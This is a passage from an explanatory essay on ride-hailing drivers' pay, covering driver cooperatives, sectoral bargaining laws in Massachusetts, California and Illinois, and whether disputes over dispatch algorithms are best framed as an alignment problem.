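In the Colorado project behind FairFare, by contrast, drivers helped choose what to investigate. According to Calacci and colleagues, the union had tried and failed to pass a transparency bill in 2023, and some organizers blamed this on lobbyists who could cite the platforms' internal data. Drivers were interested in investigating misleading bonuses, but to study offers they would have had to take screenshots within 15 to 30 seconds, often while driving. The union and the researchers settled on the take rate partly because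 they could measure it.

By participating, the drivers got evidence they wanted and used it to help pass a law. But the platforms' control over data still limited which questions the drivers could ask, and they got no say over the formula. Calacci and colleagues acknowledge the common criticism that such projects can burden communities with producing data for researchers.

### Driver-owned cooperatives

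Drivers who own the platform can change its objective without anyone else's permission. The Drivers Cooperative, which launched in New York in 2021, belongs to its drivers. A cooperative can pay its members what would otherwise be profit and show them the formula that sets their pay.

A cooperative's main difficulty is its small size. Riders want a car nearby, and drivers want riders, so a new app with few of either is unattractive to both. Suppose a cooperative saves $2 per trip because it doesn't have to pay investors, but its cars take 10 minutes to arrive instead of 4. It might have to give the whole $2 to riders to make up for the longer wait. A cooperative may do better with customers who book in advance, such as hospitals and public agencies, because they care less about having the nearest car.

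Even a successful cooperative would have to decide whose income to maximize. Suppose customers pay $2,400 an hour for 200 trips, running the app costs $600 an hour, and 100 drivers are online. Each driver makes $18 an hour. If 80 drivers could handle the same trips, each would make $22.50, so the members have a reason not to replace the next 20 who leave. The economist Benjamin Ward described this tendency of worker-run firms in 1958. Real cooperatives don't always behave this way, and members may value growth or solidarity. Still, ownership by drivers doesn't ensure fair treatment of people who would like to become drivers.

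### Bargaining for a whole industry

Three US states now let ride-hailing drivers bargain collectively without becoming employees. In sectoral bargaining, one union negotiates with all the major companies in an industry, and the agreement covers every driver. Without special legislation, independent contractors who agree on prices and companies that coordinate what they pay both risk breaking antitrust law. Massachusetts therefore declared it state policy "to displace competition with regulation" of drivers' terms, under state supervision.

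Massachusetts voters approved their law in November 2024. The state certified the App Drivers Union on May 22, 2026, according to the Massachusetts Department of Labor Relations' *Rideshare Driver Unionization*. The union's approximately 70,000 drivers may form the largest new private-sector bargaining unit since 1941, according to the Center for American Progress' *Fast Facts About Massachusetts Rideshare Sectoral Bargaining*. The union doesn't represent food couriers.

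Talks with Uber and Lyft began in August. By mid-November, the two sides had tentatively agreed on grievances and arbitration but disagreed about how the companies may deactivate drivers, and they hadn't yet discussed pay (Solis, 2026, *Rideshare drivers plan rally amid Uber, Lyft contract talks*). Union leaders complained that the companies lacked urgency (Adame, 2026, *Massachusetts rideshare drivers rally for fair contract, higher wages*). Lyft says it is bargaining in good faith.

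Since November 18, either side has been able to ask for a mediator. If mediation fails, either can request arbitration. The state must first hold a vote in which drivers choose between arbitration and getting rid of the union, so a union that requests arbitration risks being voted out. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bargaining, Impasse resolution procedures, and final determination by the Secretary of Labor* (2024) directs the arbitrator to consider the cost of living and what the companies can afford, and to aim for pay high enough that drivers don't need public benefits. The state's labor secretary must approve the result.

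The laws also settle some of the conflict among drivers by deciding who votes. In California, drivers may help choose a union only if they have given at least the median number of rides over six months, with the median calculated among drivers who gave 20 or more. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1340* (2025) explains that drivers with more than a casual connection to the industry have more at stake. That is reasonable, but it changes who holds the deciding vote. Suppose nine drivers do 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80 rides a week, and those who drive more want a tighter cap on access. The middle voter, who decides, is the driver with 10 rides if all nine vote, but the driver with 40 if only those at or above the median vote.

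A small minority can also choose the union. In California, support from 30% of eligible drivers is enough unless a rival union or opposing drivers collect as many signatures within 30 days. That 30% could be as few as 15% of the drivers on the list. The union must then represent all drivers fairly, including those who couldn't vote. In Massachusetts and Illinois, every driver with at least 100 trips in the previous quarter, or about eight a week, can vote on a negotiated agreement.

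### Whether a union can bargain over the algorithm

| | Massachusetts | California | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Became law | November 2024 | October 2025 | August 2026 |
| Drivers, approximately | 70,000 | 800,000 | 100,000 |
| Companies must bargain over pay | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An arbitrator can impose higher pay | Yes, with state approval | No | Yes, with state approval |
| Control of the algorithm | No exception in the section on bargaining | Reserved to each company | Reserved to each company |

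California and Illinois make pay a mandatory subject of bargaining but give each company "exclusive control" over its pricing, software and algorithm, which no agreement may take away. The most natural reading is that a union can negotiate how much drivers earn but not how the software calculates each offer. Under that reading, drivers can negotiate constraints on the algorithm, but the company still chooses its objective.

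A constraint can be enough, since a pay floor rules out low offers whatever the software maximizes. But if a union demanded that refusing trips must not lower a driver's later offers, it would call this a rule about earnings, and the company would call it control of its algorithm. Nobody has yet tested whether a union can bargain for such a rule. The bargaining section of the Massachusetts law covers wages and working conditions without an exception for algorithms, so the union there seems to have the best chance of getting one.

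California's law is the weakest on pay. An arbitrator can impose terms on subjects such as paid leave, appeals against deactivation, and what drivers see on offers and receipts, but the companies can refuse recommendations on pay above Proposition 22's minimum. The Illinois General Assembly's *Transportation Network Driver Labor Relations Act* requires agreements to cover compensation and lets an arbitrator decide it.

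Even a good pay agreement could lose some of its value if new drivers log in and everyone waits longer. California forbids agreements that restrict the freedom to choose work opportunities, which probably makes it difficult to cap how many drivers can log in. In Illinois, a state-certified union can receive 16 cents per trip, from a fee on the companies, to educate drivers, bargain and enforce their rights. An agreement that raised pay but reduced trips would therefore reduce the union's funding, though at 16 cents a trip this is unlikely to matter much more to the union than what its members want.

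### Unions without employee status

Fong asks whether these unions legitimize a business model that avoids minimum wage laws. British Columbia instead classified platform workers as employees in 2023, which allowed about 1,000 Uber drivers in Victoria to unionize. In April 2026 they won what Fong describes as the first contract of its kind in North America. Employees still have a legal minimum wage if talks fail. The Massachusetts union has far more members but no contract yet.

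The Illinois law gives this criticism some force. As long as a company complies with the law in good faith, it is treated as having met its obligations under many other state laws, including those on the minimum wage, equal pay, unemployment insurance and workers' compensation. A driver who could otherwise have shown in court that she was an employee may therefore be unable to claim the state minimum wage. This protection lapses after five years unless the state has approved an agreement by then, so companies have a reason to reach an agreement, though not necessarily one that is generous to drivers.

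California's drivers had a similar dispute about what the companies got in return. In the Governor of California's (2025) announcement, the Assembly speaker promised better pay for drivers and more affordable rides. Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' group, objected that the deal also reduced the companies' insurance obligations, saving them millions, while drivers "still aren't promised a dime". Cheaper insurance could pay for both lower fares and higher wages, but the law doesn't require the companies to spend the savings that way.

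In the Center for American Progress's *New Illinois Law Continues Momentum for Rideshare Sectoral Bargaining*, David Madland argues that sectoral bargaining suits a dispersed workforce, covers part-time drivers, and stops companies from competing by paying less. Winning employee status could also take a long time in states where companies can spend heavily on ballot measures. Madland acknowledges that states would lose their authority to run these systems if federal authorities and the courts decided that drivers are employees under federal labor law, but he considers this unlikely.

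Billet (2026), of the US Chamber of Commerce, criticized the Illinois proposal as a sweeping, state-run bargaining system for a single industry. Riders also have reason to worry. Uber and Lyft may negotiate together, and if both face the same pay increase, neither can undercut the other by avoiding it. They can then pass more of the cost on to riders, who take no part in the negotiations and must rely on the state to reject a bad agreement.

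### Is this an alignment problem?

At a rally in January 2026, the Illinois driver Brett Currin said that drivers don't set their wages or control the rules. "The algorithm, the corporations do," he said (Schweikert, 2026, *Rideshare drivers could unionize in Illinois under bill passed by General Assembly*). He is right about both the algorithm and the corporations, but they suggest different remedies.

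Calling this an alignment problem is useful because it draws attention to the objective. Somebody chose what the algorithm maximizes and could have chosen something else, even if the platform says the algorithm simply balances supply and demand. The framing also distinguishes software that fails to do what its operator wants from software that does it but harms other people, and it turns a vague demand for fairness into specific questions about weights and constraints.

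The objection is that the dispute is really about bargaining power. Long before matching software existed, freight brokers telephoned low offers to truckers who needed a load home. In the $20 example, the platform offers $10 because enough drivers accept it. If drivers had a better alternative, the same software with the same objective would offer $14. On this view, talk of alignment makes a conflict between a company and its workers sound like a problem the company's engineers could solve. A platform could consult drivers about the formula, adopt only the suggestions that cost it nothing, and call the result aligned.

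This objection seems mostly right about why platforms choose their objectives. Better software wouldn't make Uber want to pay more, and a union that could stop drivers from accepting $10 would change the offer without any change to the code. But software does change the balance of power, because a platform can test offers on thousands of drivers an hour and learn from every refusal, while a broker on the telephone could guess how desperate a few truckers were.

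The power to choose the objective also wouldn't be enough. Suppose the Massachusetts union won complete control of dispatch and told its engineers to equalize drivers' hourly incomes. When Sühr and colleagues tried one formula for doing that on real taxi data, inequality more than quintupled, because the software kept giving trips to newcomers. Nobody in that simulation was trying to exploit drivers. The union would still have needed someone to notice that the formula didn't do what its members wanted.
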